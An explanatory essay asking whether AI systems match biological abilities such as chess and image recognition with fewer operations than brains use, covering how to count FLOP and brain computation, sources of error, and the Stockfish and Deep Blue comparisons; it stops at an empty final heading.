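# Does AI match biological abilities with less computation than biology uses?

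## The question, its history and the basic units

Computers can now do many things that animals and people do, such as playing chess, recognising objects, transcribing speech and walking on legs. Engineers can count how much arithmetic a computer does for one of these tasks, and neuroscientists can estimate, much more roughly, how much arithmetic it would take to replace the brain tissue that does the same task. Comparing the two numbers is a way to find out whether artificial intelligence (AI) uses more or less computation than biology.

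In chess, the computation a program needs can be far below estimates of what the human brain uses. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) describes an experiment in which Stockfish 8, a strong chess program, played thousands of games against slowed-down copies of itself and against older programs. Stockfish fell to the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion of the 1990s, only when slowed to about 68 million instructions per second. An Intel 486, a home computer chip from 1994, manages about 70 million. The experiment limited the search on a modern machine but not the memory, so it probably overstates how well a real 486 would play. Estimates for the human brain are often near 1e15 (a thousand trillion) operations per second.

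The second figure divided by the first suggests that the brain used about 14 million times as much computation as the chip, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Kasparov's brain was also keeping him upright and doing everything else a brain does during a chess game. The 1e15 estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, and a chip's "instruction" is not quite the same unit as an operation in the brain estimate. Even so, a ratio of 14 million leaves a lot of room for such errors.

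### One question for running, another for learning

Stated exactly, the question is this: for a given task, at the same level of performance, does the machine perform fewer operations than the biological system? The compute ratio puts the answer in one number. It is the estimated brain operations divided by the machine's operations, so a ratio above 1 means that the machine uses fewer. A brain doesn't literally multiply decimal numbers, of course. The top half of the ratio is an estimate of the arithmetic a computer would need to reproduce what the brain does. (For protein structure, the biological counterpart is a molecule folding itself up, with no brain involved, and the comparison needs separate handling.)

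The same question applies to learning the task, and the answer may well differ. The 68 million instructions per second cover only the playing, not the years of work that programmers put into Stockfish, just as a count of Kasparov's brain activity during one game leaves out his decades of practice.

Learning an ability can take far more computation than using it. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition program that needs about 1e10 operations to classify one picture and needed about 1e19 to learn how, a billion times more. Twenty years is about 6e8 seconds, so a brain running at 1e15 operations per second performs roughly 6e23 operations by adulthood. The largest AI training runs probably passed 1e26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026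 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. On those figures, the largest training runs use over a hundred times more computation than a person does growing up, though they also take in far more text than any person could read. So it's quite possible for AI to need less computation than biology to use an ability but more to acquire it.

In the 1990s, the roboticist Moravec saw a practical consequence of this split. Unlike an animal, which has to learn for itself, a robot can receive a copy of what another machine has learned. A factory could do the computationally intensive learning once on a supercomputer, then load the results into any number of robots with modest processors.

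### Operations, rates and powers of ten

An operation is a single step that a computer treats as basic. Older writing often measures speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), where an instruction may be an addition, a comparison or a fetch from memory. Writing on AI mostly counts floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer stores as digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two FLOP.

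FLOP measures a total amount of computation, while FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures a rate, just as miles measure distance and miles per hour measure speed. Confusing the two makes a comparison invalid. By Carlsmith's figures, a V100, a data-centre chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, can do up to 1e14 FLOP/s. At that rate, it does 3.6e17 FLOP in an hour. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost around $1 billion, does about 4e17 FLOP/s, so it can do the same work in roughly a second.

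The "e" stands for a power of ten, so 1e15 is a 1 followed by fifteen zeros and 4e17 is a 4 followed by seventeen. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Estimates of the brain's computation are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, so the difference between 1e15 and 2e15 hardly matters.

Counting FLOP leaves out memory and communication. However fast a processor's arithmetic is, it sits idle if it can't store its numbers or fetch them quickly. Carlsmith cites a large brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store its connections and so had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith's own estimates assume that a machine has enough memory and communication to keep its arithmetic units busy. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, instead measured communication directly by counting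 how often signals cross a connection. By that measure, the brain was between equal to and thirty times ahead of the best supercomputer of the day. FLOP remain the most convenient common unit because people have published FLOP figures for so many AI systems, but a ratio in FLOP compares only one of several resources.

### Artificial networks and biological ones

Most current AI consists of neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes these as layers of connected nodes, loosely modelled on brain cells. Information becomes more abstract as it passes through the layers. In an image network, the early layers might pick out edges and the later ones faces. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. A node multiplies each input by the weight of its connection and adds up the results, so a node with a thousand inputs uses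 about 2,000 FLOP each time it runs. These multiplications and additions make up most of the arithmetic in modern AI.

The weights, together with some other adjustable numbers, are the network's parameters. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which a US congressional commission publishes for non-specialists, defines parameters as the learned values that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Training sets these values. An algorithm adjusts them slightly to reduce the network's error on an example, and repeats this over an immense number of examples. Running the trained network, which specialists call "inference", means giving it a new input and collecting the output. The operations used in training are the network's training compute, and those used in running it are its runtime compute.

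Runtime compute for a task isn't always fixed. Some recent systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Bengio and colleagues report that this has produced large gains in mathematics and coding but requires more computation on each use. A fair comparison therefore has to state how much runtime compute the system used.

Not every machine worth comparing is a neural network. People wrote Stockfish 8's rules for judging a position by hand.

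Neurons are the cells that do most of the brain's signalling. In the standard picture, which Carlsmith (2020) explains in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along a fibre that branches towards other neurons. When a spike reaches a synapse, the junction between a branch and another neuron, it can release chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. A human brain has around 1e11 neurons and 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. For rough purposes, people treat a synapse as the biological version of a weight, but a synapse also changes with experience and has chemistry that a single number may not capture. Disagreement about how much of that chemistry matters is a large part of why estimates of the brain's computation differ.

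### From predicting a date to asking how much is enough

The comparison began as a way to forecast AI. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already detected edges and motion roughly as the retina does. He scaled up the computation those programs needed from the retina to the whole brain and got 100 million MIPS, or 1e14 instructions per second. The biggest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of that. But Moravec pointed out that nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person when people were plentiful and far less expensive. He therefore extended the price trend to estimate when a brain's worth of computing would cost about $1,000, and put that in the 2020s.

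Some of Moravec's colleagues thought this absurd, given how little AI had achieved in fifty years. He replied that for thirty of those years, AI researchers had been stuck with computers of about 1 MIPS, barely enough to match an insect. He also checked his estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS when it played chess, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought this was consistent with his estimate because Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess.

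The figures fitted because Deep Blue ran 1997 software. If we replace Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS with Stockfish's 68, the same reasoning implies that Kasparov applied less than a millionth of his brain to the game. Either that is true in some sense, or the computation a machine needs for a given level of play reveals much more about its program than about the brain. We can't determine which from Moravec's check.

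The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar forecast with a larger number. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, takes 1e16 calculations per second as enough to reproduce what the brain's regions do, and 1e19 as enough for a simulation that follows each connection in more detail. Using the lower figure, he expected $1,000 to buy as much computing as one human brain around 2023 and as much as all human brains by 2049. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he called processing power necessary but not sufficient and expected the software to be largely ready by 2029. But the research group AI Impacts, in its page on *The Singularity Is Near*, finds that his predicted date of 2045 for the "singularity" seems to rest largely on extrapolating hardware progress.

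Moravec may have been roughly right about the timing of human-level AI, for reasons that were only partly right. Grace estimates that hardware equal to his brain estimate was available for $100 an hour some time before 2015, but no human-level AI came with it. The decade he named looks much better. Bengio and colleagues describe leading systems that pass professional exams in law and medicine and write working software, which they could not do reliably three years earlier. But developers trained those systems on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, far more hardware than the one cheap computer per mind that Moravec expected.

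Carlsmith's 2020 report changed the question to how much computing is *enough* to do what the brain does, given the right software. He left aside which computer is "equal" to a brain, a question he thinks is not well defined. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when you know of only one existing bridge. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but 50,000 might be enough too. If it is made of steel, asking how many bricks it is "equivalent" to makes little sense until someone says what the comparison is for.

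He concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and gave less than a one-in-ten chance that more than 1e21 is needed. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists a lower estimate by Eric Drexler, under 1e15, based on comparing particular AI systems with the brain functions they resemble. It also lists figures from 1e18 to 1e25 by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for emulating a brain at various levels of detail.

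An estimate based on the brain gives an amount of computation that should be enough to match the brain's abilities, but it can't show how much of that computation is unnecessary. Comparisons of single abilities can help show this, because a machine that already does one of the brain's jobs is a second working example, and its computation is easy to count.

AI and biology can be compared on many more abilities than in 2020. Bengio and colleagues list systems that converse in many languages, generate images and video, predict the structures of biological molecules and, in July 2025, solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Other abilities can't yet be compared at equal performance because machines still fall short of animals. For example, robots still could not do useful housework according to the same evidence, which runs to December 2025.

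If machines often match biology with fewer operations, existing computers might be able to run human-level AI as soon as someone finds the right software. This situation is known as hardware overhang, and it means powerful AI could be nearer than we would expect from the price of hardware. It would also make a sudden takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it) easier to imagine, because the new software could spread quickly across existing machines.

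### Fewer operations can still mean more energy

These ratios compare numbers of operations, not energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so if it does the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP/s, it gets 5e13 FLOP per joule. A processor that does 1e14 FLOP/s and draws 300 watts gets about 3e11 FLOP per joule, making it roughly 150 times less efficient. A program on that processor could do a job with a hundred times fewer operations than the brain and still use more energy. The energy comparison is as uncertain as the brain estimate. If the brain does 1e13 FLOP/s, the processor is nearly as efficient per operation, and if the brain does 1e17, the processor is some 15,000 times less efficient.

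The website Foxxe Labs estimates that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, used as much energy as one brain uses in about 7,300 years. The estimate is rough, and unlike an educated brain, the trained model can be copied any number of times. Part of the difference in energy use may arise because brains keep memory and computation in the same place, while an ordinary computer has to move numbers back and forth between the two. A FLOP count doesn't include that movement.

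## Counting a machine's operations and setting up a fair ratio

An estimate of the whole brain's computation isn't yet a compute ratio. We also need the share of the brain that works on the task, the time it takes, and the number of operations a machine needs to do the same task equally well:

**compute ratio = (brain FLOP/s × task share × seconds taken) ÷ machine FLOP**

The task share is the hardest part of the ratio to determine and the machine's operations are the easiest, although published counts of those operations often differ by a factor of two and sometimes by far more.

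### Fixing the task and the level

"Recognising objects" is too vague a task for us to count the operations it needs. We first have to define the input, the output and the required score. For example, the task could be to name the main object in each photograph from a list of 1,000 categories and get 80% of them right on the first guess.

A fair ratio compares people with a machine that scores as well as they do, because more accurate networks can use far more operations. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) lists operation counts for image networks released between 2012 and 2021. AlexNet, from 2012, gets 56% of first guesses right on a standard test and uses 1.4e9 FLOP per picture. EfficientNet-L2, from 2021, gets 90% right and uses 1.04e12, over 700 times as many. If people score 90% on a set of pictures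 and we compare them with a network only as accurate as AlexNet, the brain-to-machine ratio could easily be hundreds of times too high.

The definition should also include the number of attempts. AlexNet's ten-crop score comes from running the network on ten crops of each picture and averaging the ten answers. Papers usually give the FLOP for one run, so anyone who quotes the ten-crop score has to multiply that figure by ten.

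### Counting the machine's operations

In a dense layer, every input connects to every output. *Measuring what Really Matters* (2021) derives the number of operations for a layer with N inputs and M outputs: N × M multiplications, M × (N − 1) additions to sum the products, and M more to add a constant to each output. The total is exactly 2 × N × M, so a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs uses 2 million FLOP.

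Each connection in such a layer has its own weight, so the usual rule for a dense network is 2 × parameters used × inputs processed. For a language model, the inputs are tokens (words or pieces of words), including both those it reads and those it writes. A model with 10 billion parameters that reads 300 tokens and writes 200 uses about 2 × 1e10 × 500 = 1e13 FLOP. If it also writes 5,000 tokens of working before it answers, the total is about 1.1e14 FLOP.

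The "parameters used" may be far fewer than the model's total. Some language models divide their weights into groups called experts and send each token through only a few of them. *Estimation*, the counting rules that the research group Epoch AI follows for its database of AI models, includes only the active experts. The rule also leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in the text, which grows with the text's length.

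Image networks often use convolutional layers, in which a small filter slides across the picture and applies the same weights at every position. Doubling the parameter count greatly underestimates the operations in such a layer, because the layer uses each weight thousands of times. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the number of operations as roughly 2 × K² × C × D × H × W. K is the width of the filter, C and D are the numbers of input and output channels (a colour picture starts with three, for red, green and blue), and H and W are the height and width of the output grid.

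A convolutional layer with 3-by-3 filters, 64 input channels, 64 output channels and a 56-by-56 grid has about 37,000 weights. It uses each weight at 3,136 positions, with one multiplication and one addition each time, so it needs 2.3e8 FLOP. Estimating the FLOP as twice the number of parameters would give only 74,000. The cost of the network is the sum over all its layers. Doubling the height and width of the picture roughly quadruples that sum but adds no parameters to the filters.

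It's easy to miscount operations. The worked example in the same guide gives 1.0e12 FLOP for a layer, but the guide's own formula gives 1.6e8. The number of parameters can serve as a rough check because it tends to rise with FLOP, since designers usually enlarge everything together. Desislavov and colleagues found a correlation between the two of 0.77 for convolutional networks and 0.99 for transformers, the design behind most language models.

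To count a traditional chess program's operations, we multiply the number of positions it examines by the instructions it runs on each. A million positions at 1,000 instructions each make 1e9 instructions per move. These are mostly whole-number operations rather than FLOP. Epoch AI records whole-number operations for older systems where those were the relevant ones, which is reasonable as long as they are labeled as such. If a neural network evaluates the positions, we instead multiply the number of positions by the FLOP the network uses on each.

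Training a network on an example means running it and then working out how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations as the run. Training compute is therefore about 3 × the FLOP of one run × the number of examples × the number of passes through them. For a language model, this becomes 6 × parameters × tokens.

### Errors in published counts

The most common error is a factor of two, which comes from counting a multiplication plus an addition as one operation instead of two. *A Highly Effective Low-Rank Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the field has no consensus on how to count, and itself counts the pair as one. So does *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced the ResNet family of image networks and gives 3.6 billion "FLOPs (multiply-adds)" for a version with 34 layers. Chip makers count the pair as two, which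 makes that figure 7.2e9 FLOP. Carlsmith's round figure of 1e10 for the larger ResNet-152 may also count the pair as one, since Desislavov and colleagues, who double such figures, list the network at 2.3e10. An uncorrected count halves the machine's apparent computation and so doubles the ratio of biology's computation to the machine's.

Using a chip's peak speed causes an error in the other direction. When a developer publishes only the hardware and the running time, we have to multiply the number of chips by their speed and the time. But the speed on a data sheet is a maximum. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) gives the example of the H100, an AI chip rated at 989 trillion FLOP/s, which could do at most 3.6e18 FLOP in an hour. Large training runs typically reach 30% to 50% of the peak, according to Epoch AI, so a realistic figure is 1.1e18 to 1.8e18. Part of the loss comes from waiting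 for memory. Using the peak figure therefore overstates the machine's operations by a factor of two or three, and makes the ratio too low by the same factor.

A data sheet also lists several speeds, because a chip performs more operations per second when the numbers are shorter. For chips that researchers used in 2021, Epoch AI gives an average peak of 6.5e13 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and 3.7e14 with 16-bit numbers, nearly six times as fast. Some sheets list an even higher speed, marked with an asterisk, that applies only when many of the weights are zero.

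Counting operations from the network's design avoids these problems, but it still treats an operation on two 8-bit numbers the same as one on two 32-bit numbers, which needs much more circuitry. Epoch AI doesn't adjust for the difference. Nobody has established how many bits of precision to assign to a brain's "operations", so any adjustment would be guesswork. It is more sensible to state the number format and leave the count unadjusted. Automatic counting tools aren't a safe check either. Epoch AI found that they overcount, undercount and skip operations they don't recognise.

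### Counting the brain's side

For a human task, the starting point is the whole-brain rate, which Carlsmith puts at 1e15 FLOP/s, with anything from 1e13 to 1e17 plausible.

Estimates of the share of the brain's computation used for a task usually come from anatomy. If a region with a tenth of the brain's neurons performs the task, a tenth is a natural first guess. This could be wrong because regions differ in how many synapses each neuron has, and signalling at synapses may account for much of the computation.

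The deeper difficulty is that a brain region rarely does only one job. While the visual cortex identifies a cup, it also helps to judge the cup's distance and guide a hand towards it. Some of the same cells take part in all of this, so no measurement can divide their work neatly between the tasks. Eleni Shor, who compared honey bees with image networks in a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong under the name guicost, notes that Carlsmith allowed anything from 0.3% to 10% of the visual cortex for classifying images. The highest figure is more than thirty times the lowest, and the uncertainty about the whole brain adds to that range.

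At the upper end of a defensible range, we count the entire region, and at the lower end, only the activity that would stop if the animal no longer had to do the task. We shouldn't choose a share because it gives the answer we want, as Moravec came close to doing when he supposed that Kasparov used a thirtieth of his brain for chess.

Time is easier to measure, but experimenters don't always publish it. Shor could work out that a bee's visit to the apparatus lasted under 30 seconds, but had to guess that choosing a picture took about five seconds. Reaction times include the time needed to move, which may not be part of the task. For continuous activities such as listening or walking, we can avoid the problem by comparing rates. We multiply the brain's FLOP/s by the task share, then divide by the FLOP/s of a machine that keeps up in real time.

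### A worked example

Suppose a person and a neural network each correctly name the species in 90% of a set of bird photographs. The network's developers report 2 billion multiply-adds per look, and the network averages five looks at each photograph, so it uses 2e9 × 2 × 5 = 2e10 FLOP. We allow a factor of two either way for operations the developers left out or counted differently. The person takes about half a second to recognise a bird, and we guess that the task uses 1% of the brain.

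| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain (FLOP/s) | 1e13 | 1e15 | 1e17 |
| Task share | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Seconds taken | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brain FLOP for the task | 2.5e9 | 5e12 | 1e16 |
| Machine FLOP | 4e10 | 2e10 | 1e10 |
| **Compute ratio** | **0.06** | **250** | **1,000,000** |

In the central case, the brain uses 250 times as many operations as the machine. The machine's figures run from high to low because the ratio falls as the machine uses more operations.

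The outer columns overstate the uncertainty, since they assume that every input is wrong at once and in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the standard way to combine them is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. In orders of magnitude either side of the central value, the errors are 2 for the whole brain, 1 for the task share, 0.3 for the time and 0.3 for the machine. The combined error is √(4 + 1 + 0.09 + 0.09), or about 2.28. That is a factor of about 190 in each direction, so the ratio runs from 1.3 to about 47,000. The machine probably uses fewer operations, but we can't rule out that the two counts are close.

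Nearly all of that width comes from the brain estimate. Knowing the machine's count exactly would only reduce 2.28 to 2.26. Tracking down the last 20% of a machine's operations is therefore not worth the effort, but a tenfold mistake, such as forgetting AlexNet's ten crops, would still shift the whole range. Epoch AI labels its own figures "speculative" when they could be off by a factor of 31 in either direction, and the whole-brain estimate could be off by a factor of 100.

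An error in the whole-brain estimate changes the ratio for every human task by the same factor. If the true figure is 1e13 rather than 1e15, all of these ratios fall by a factor of a hundred. We can therefore be more confident about which of two tasks has the higher ratio than about the value of either ratio.

### Faults that the error range doesn't cover

Even when every number is right, a ratio can mislead because of what it compares. Adding two six-digit numbers takes a computer one FLOP. A person needs a couple of seconds and, Shor supposes, a significant fraction of a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s. The ratio is in the quadrillions, but it is almost no evidence of how much computation intelligence needs. Human brains didn't evolve to do quick sums, so they use tissue suited to other work, whereas chips are designed to do addition.

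The ratio is higher, sometimes absurdly so, for tasks that brains didn't evolve to do. The best correction is to choose tasks close to what the animal does to survive. Where that's impossible, as with chess, it's safer to treat the ratio as an upper limit on the machine's advantage at tasks brains are good at.

A subtler selection effect biases the ratios in the same direction. We can form a ratio only when a machine has reached the brain's level, so any list of ratios leaves out the tasks brains still do better. Carlsmith reports that Paul Christiano, one of his technical advisers, expected that some tasks use most of the brain's resources and that the brain performs them about as efficiently as possible. Ratios for those tasks couldn't be much above 1, and they may well be the last tasks on which machines match the brain. A list of ratios should therefore come with a list of the tasks machines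 can't yet match.

The next fault is comparing a machine that does one thing with a brain region that does many. Shor's central estimate was that bees used about 1,000 times as much computation as the image network. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that bees also use their eyes to detect movement and judge depth, and can probably handle kinds of pictures that the network couldn't. He guessed that AI with broad abilities would have about a 20-fold advantage over the human brain.

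*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) simulates an outcome that depends on only 10 of 1,000 possible factors. A model that contains just those 10 needs 10 multiplications for each prediction, while one that includes all 1,000 needs a hundred times as many. The narrow model works well with less computation as long as someone has already worked out which factors matter. If it leaves one of them out, its accuracy stops improving however much data it gets.

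The ratio is higher when the machine does a narrower range of tasks than the brain region. We can correct for this by lowering the task share, so that we count only the part of the brain region's work that the machine also does, or by choosing a machine as versatile as the brain region. Doing both would correct for the machine's narrowness twice.

Equal scores on a standard test don't guarantee equal ability. Thompson and colleagues cite two studies from 2019 of image networks that did well on the usual test pictures. Performance dropped by 11% to 14% on new pictures collected to resemble the old ones, and by 45% when objects appeared at unusual angles and in unusual poses. If people do better than the networks on such pictures, the ratio is too high, because a network that truly matched people would probably need to be bigger. Researchers can correct for this by testing both people and machines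 on new material and counting the operations of a machine that does as well as people.

The animal's score can also be wrong. Shah pointed out that a bee might recognise the right picture 90% of the time but fly to it only 60% of the time, because sometimes it wants to do something else. An experimenter who looks for a machine that scores 60% will then choose one that is too weak and uses too little computation, so the ratio will again be too high.

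The ratio depends on which machine is chosen, and it is higher for machines that use less computation. Desislavov and colleagues list two image networks from September 2014 with similar accuracy. GoogLeNet got 70% of first guesses right with 3.0e9 FLOP, and VGG-16 got 72% right with 3.1e10. Comparing people with GoogLeNet instead of VGG-16 would have made the ratio about ten times higher. By 2017, MobileNet reached 71% with 1.1e9 FLOP, which would raise the ratio further.

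To find out how little computation is enough, we want the most efficient machine that matches the biological ability, but an ordinary machine is better for describing how much AI typically uses. A careful comparison gives both, with dates, because the most efficient network of one year can look wasteful a few years later. In 2019, a network that used the same amount of computation per picture as AlexNet classified 79% of pictures correctly, compared with AlexNet's 56%.

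The largest error comes from comparing the computation one system uses to perform a task with the computation the other uses to learn it. Dividing what a brain uses to recognise one object by what ResNet-152 used in training gives a ratio about a billion times too low, while dividing a childhood of brain activity by the computation needed to classify one picture gives a ratio far too high. The only way to correct this is to calculate separate ratios for performing and learning.

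### A checklist for published comparisons

1. Do the brain and the machine do the same task at the same score, on material that is new to both?
2. Does the machine's figure cover the whole job, including repeated looks, discarded attempts and intermediate working?
3. Is a multiply-add one operation or two? If the figure comes from chip speed, did someone reduce the peak to a realistic level?
4. Where does the task share come from, and what happens to the ratio if it is ten times smaller?
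5. Is the task something the animal evolved to do?
6. How narrow is the machine, and would a leaner or larger one from the same year change the answer?
7. Are both figures for running, or both for learning?
8. Does the comparison give a range, and does the conclusion still hold at the low end?

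## Chess

Chess allows an unusually clean comparison between people and programs, because both face the same board and clock and can be rated with the same formula, which comes from the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 100 points means about 64% of the available points, 200 means 76% and 400 means 91%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so ratings from two groups of players who never meet may not be comparable. Kasparov's rating was about 2850 in 1997.

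### How a program chooses a move

A traditional chess program generates every legal move, then every reply, then every answer to each reply, building a tree of positions. At some depth it stops and scores the positions with an evaluation function, a formula that measures in units of a pawn and depends mostly on which pieces are left and where they stand. It then works backwards through the tree. A position takes the value of its best continuation if it is the program's turn, and of the continuation worst for the program if it is the opponent's. Claude Shannon set out this design in 1949. *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999), written by the chips' designer, states that later programs all follow it.

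With 30 legal moves in each position, searching the tree four plies deep (a ply is one move by one player) means examining 30⁴, or 810,000, final positions. Alpha-beta pruning can avoid most of them. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level and is now examining another that leaves its queen undefended. Once it finds the reply that wins the queen, it can reject the move without examining the remaining replies. If the program always examines the best moves first, it needs only 30² + 30² − 1 = 1,799 final positions, so it can search about twice as deep for the same work. It saves nothing if it examines the worst moves first.

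A program that stops searching at a fixed depth can misjudge the position. If the last move is a queen taking a defended pawn, the program counts the pawn without searching the recapture. Programs therefore follow captures until the exchanges run out. Hsu cites an early measurement in which this was worth four extra plies. Following captures usually multiplies the number of positions by only two to four, whereas four more plies of full search can multiply it by a thousand.

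### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue had 480 custom chess chips, each of which could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. In practice, the whole system searched about 200 million a second, or 36 billion in the three minutes allowed for a move. Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to process each position as the chips did. At that rate, matching Deep Blue would take up to 8e12 instructions per second, or 1.4e15 per move. Moravec's figure of 3 million MIPS, or 3e12 instructions per second, is less than half of that per-second total.

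Both figures estimate what an ordinary computer would need to reproduce Deep Blue's chess, not what its chips literally did. We estimate the brain's operations in the same way. According to Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998), Deep Blue had only about a thousand MIPS of general-purpose power.

A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s for 180 seconds performs 1.8e17 FLOP. We don't know what share of that goes into chess, so we assume 1% to 100%, or 1.8e15 to 1.8e17 FLOP. Dividing by Hsu's figure gives a brain-to-machine compute ratio of about 1.3 to 125, so the machine may have used nearly as much computation as the human player in 1997.

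Deep Blue's team wasn't trying to minimize computation, though. Hsu thought more work on the software could have made the machine two to four times as fast, but the team spent the time on chess knowledge. In its first match against Kasparov, in 1996, Deep Blue had been level after four games, but he then worked out its weaknesses and won the last two easily.

### Slowing a modern program down

In a 2020 experiment, a LessWrong contributor called Hippke found that Stockfish 8 played at Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz 486 from 1994. On a good desktop computer from 1997, the program reached about 3,000 Elo.

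Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, repeated the work in a form that others could reproduce. The starting point was a published rating of 3302 for Stockfish 8 on a machine that searched 777,000 positions a second. At 22.5 seconds a move, that is 17.5 million positions per move. Hippke then made Stockfish play a copy of itself with half the thinking time, noted the difference in rating, and went on halving. Each comparison took 100 games at first and 1,000 for the slower copies. Some of the steps were:

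| Positions per move | Estimated Elo | Points lost in the last halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | – |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 35 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 175 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 277 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

Halving the thinking time lowers a slow machine's rating much more than a fast one's. Interpolating between the rows gives an estimate of about 83,000 positions searched per move to match Kasparov's rating of 2850, compared with Deep Blue's 36 billion.

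Hippke measured only the gaps between neighbouring copies, all on modern hardware. The ratings come from adding up those gaps, so an error in one gap affects the ratings of all the slower copies. The gaps are uneven. The halving that crosses Kasparov's level lowers the rating by 175 points, while the ones on either side lower it by 53 and 86. Matching positions per move to a particular year takes a further inference, and the first experiment puts Kasparov's level on hardware from 1994, the second on hardware from 1997. Hippke considers the second closer to reality because it relies on Stockfish's speed on real chips instead of their MIPS ratings, but allows an error of "a factor of a few" for anything before 2000.

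Another reason not to rely on the MIPS figures is that one of Hippke's columns of speeds may well have the wrong label. The speeds for the 2020 test, in MIPS, are practically the same numbers as those for the 2021 test, in thousands of positions per move, including 68.3 for the step nearest Kasparov. These are different quantities, and there's no reason for them to agree so exactly.

In *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, a 2017 thread on the chess programming forum TalkChess, hammerklavier ran Stockfish 6 on several of the old chips. A 133 MHz 486-class chip searched 1,400 to 2,000 positions a second. Scaling that down to 100 MHz gives roughly 1,050 to 1,500 a second, or 190,000 to 270,000 in three minutes, which is more than twice the 83,000 required in Hippke's table. On these figures, the 1994 date looks safe, and the 1997 date seems too late for games at three minutes a move.

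Others rate chess engines on slow machines lower than Hippke does. In *What's the speed of a recent SF on a 80486-33 MHz ?*, hammerklavier guaranteed only 2500 to 2600 for Stockfish 7 at about 180,000 positions per move, whereas Hippke's table gives Stockfish 8 nearly 3000 at the same number of positions. If the lower rating is right, the 486 falls about 300 points short of Kasparov. Going by the slope of Hippke's table, it would have to search nearly four times as many positions to match him.

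The most common objection is about memory, which probably matters less than it seems to. Vincent Lejeune (2020) pointed out on TalkChess that Stockfish had a gigabyte of memory in Hippke's 2020 test, while a typical 486 had 4 to 8 megabytes. But Stockfish uses most of its memory to store positions it has already examined, and it can work with a much smaller store. On hammerklavier's 486 machines, the store took 16 of the 48 megabytes available. Forty-eight megabytes was a lot for the time, but 486 machines with that much memory did exist.

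A harder problem is that the rating of 3302 comes only from games between programs, which don't look for each other's weaknesses as Kasparov did in 1996. Hsu describes how the master David Levy beat Cray Blitz, a program of comparable strength, 4–0 in 1984 by playing on typical computer weaknesses. Nobody knows whether Kasparov could have done the same to Stockfish on a 486, and the rating doesn't measure this. I would guess not very often, since Stockfish 8 has far fewer of those weaknesses.

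### Old programs on new machines

Running a new chess program on an old computer shows how much less computation it needs to reach an old standard of play. Paul Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, also wanted old programs run on new computers, to measure how much more computation the old methods need to reach a new standard. The two factors can be very different. He explained that programmers tune each program for the computers of its day, so some of the apparent improvement in software is only adaptation to bigger machines. He offered up to $10,000 for a convincing test.

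Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, first tested Rebel 6, one of the strongest programs of the 1990s, against a then-current version of Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. This shows that the gap is very large, but the Elo formula can't estimate its size without at least an occasional draw.

In a more informative match between two versions of Stockfish, Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to equal Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good desktop chip became only about 8 times as fast at running Stockfish in those years, and giving Stockfish 3 that much extra speed raised its rating by 189 points. The full gap was 379 points on a rating list that includes many programs, but 631 when versions of Stockfish played only each other. Hippke concluded that better software accounted for 50% to 70% of the progress. All the games were played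 at 30 seconds or less, so software's share could be different at tournament speed.

The difference between 379 and 631 also matters for the slowed-down Stockfish, because games between versions of the same program exaggerate rating gaps, and Hippke's table consists entirely of such games. The slow copies may be stronger than their ratings in the table. Stockfish's developers also mostly test it at millions of positions per move, and Hippke thinks a version rewritten for old hardware might run a few times faster. So 83,000 positions is unlikely to be the fewest a program would need to match Kasparov.

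### The ratio for one move

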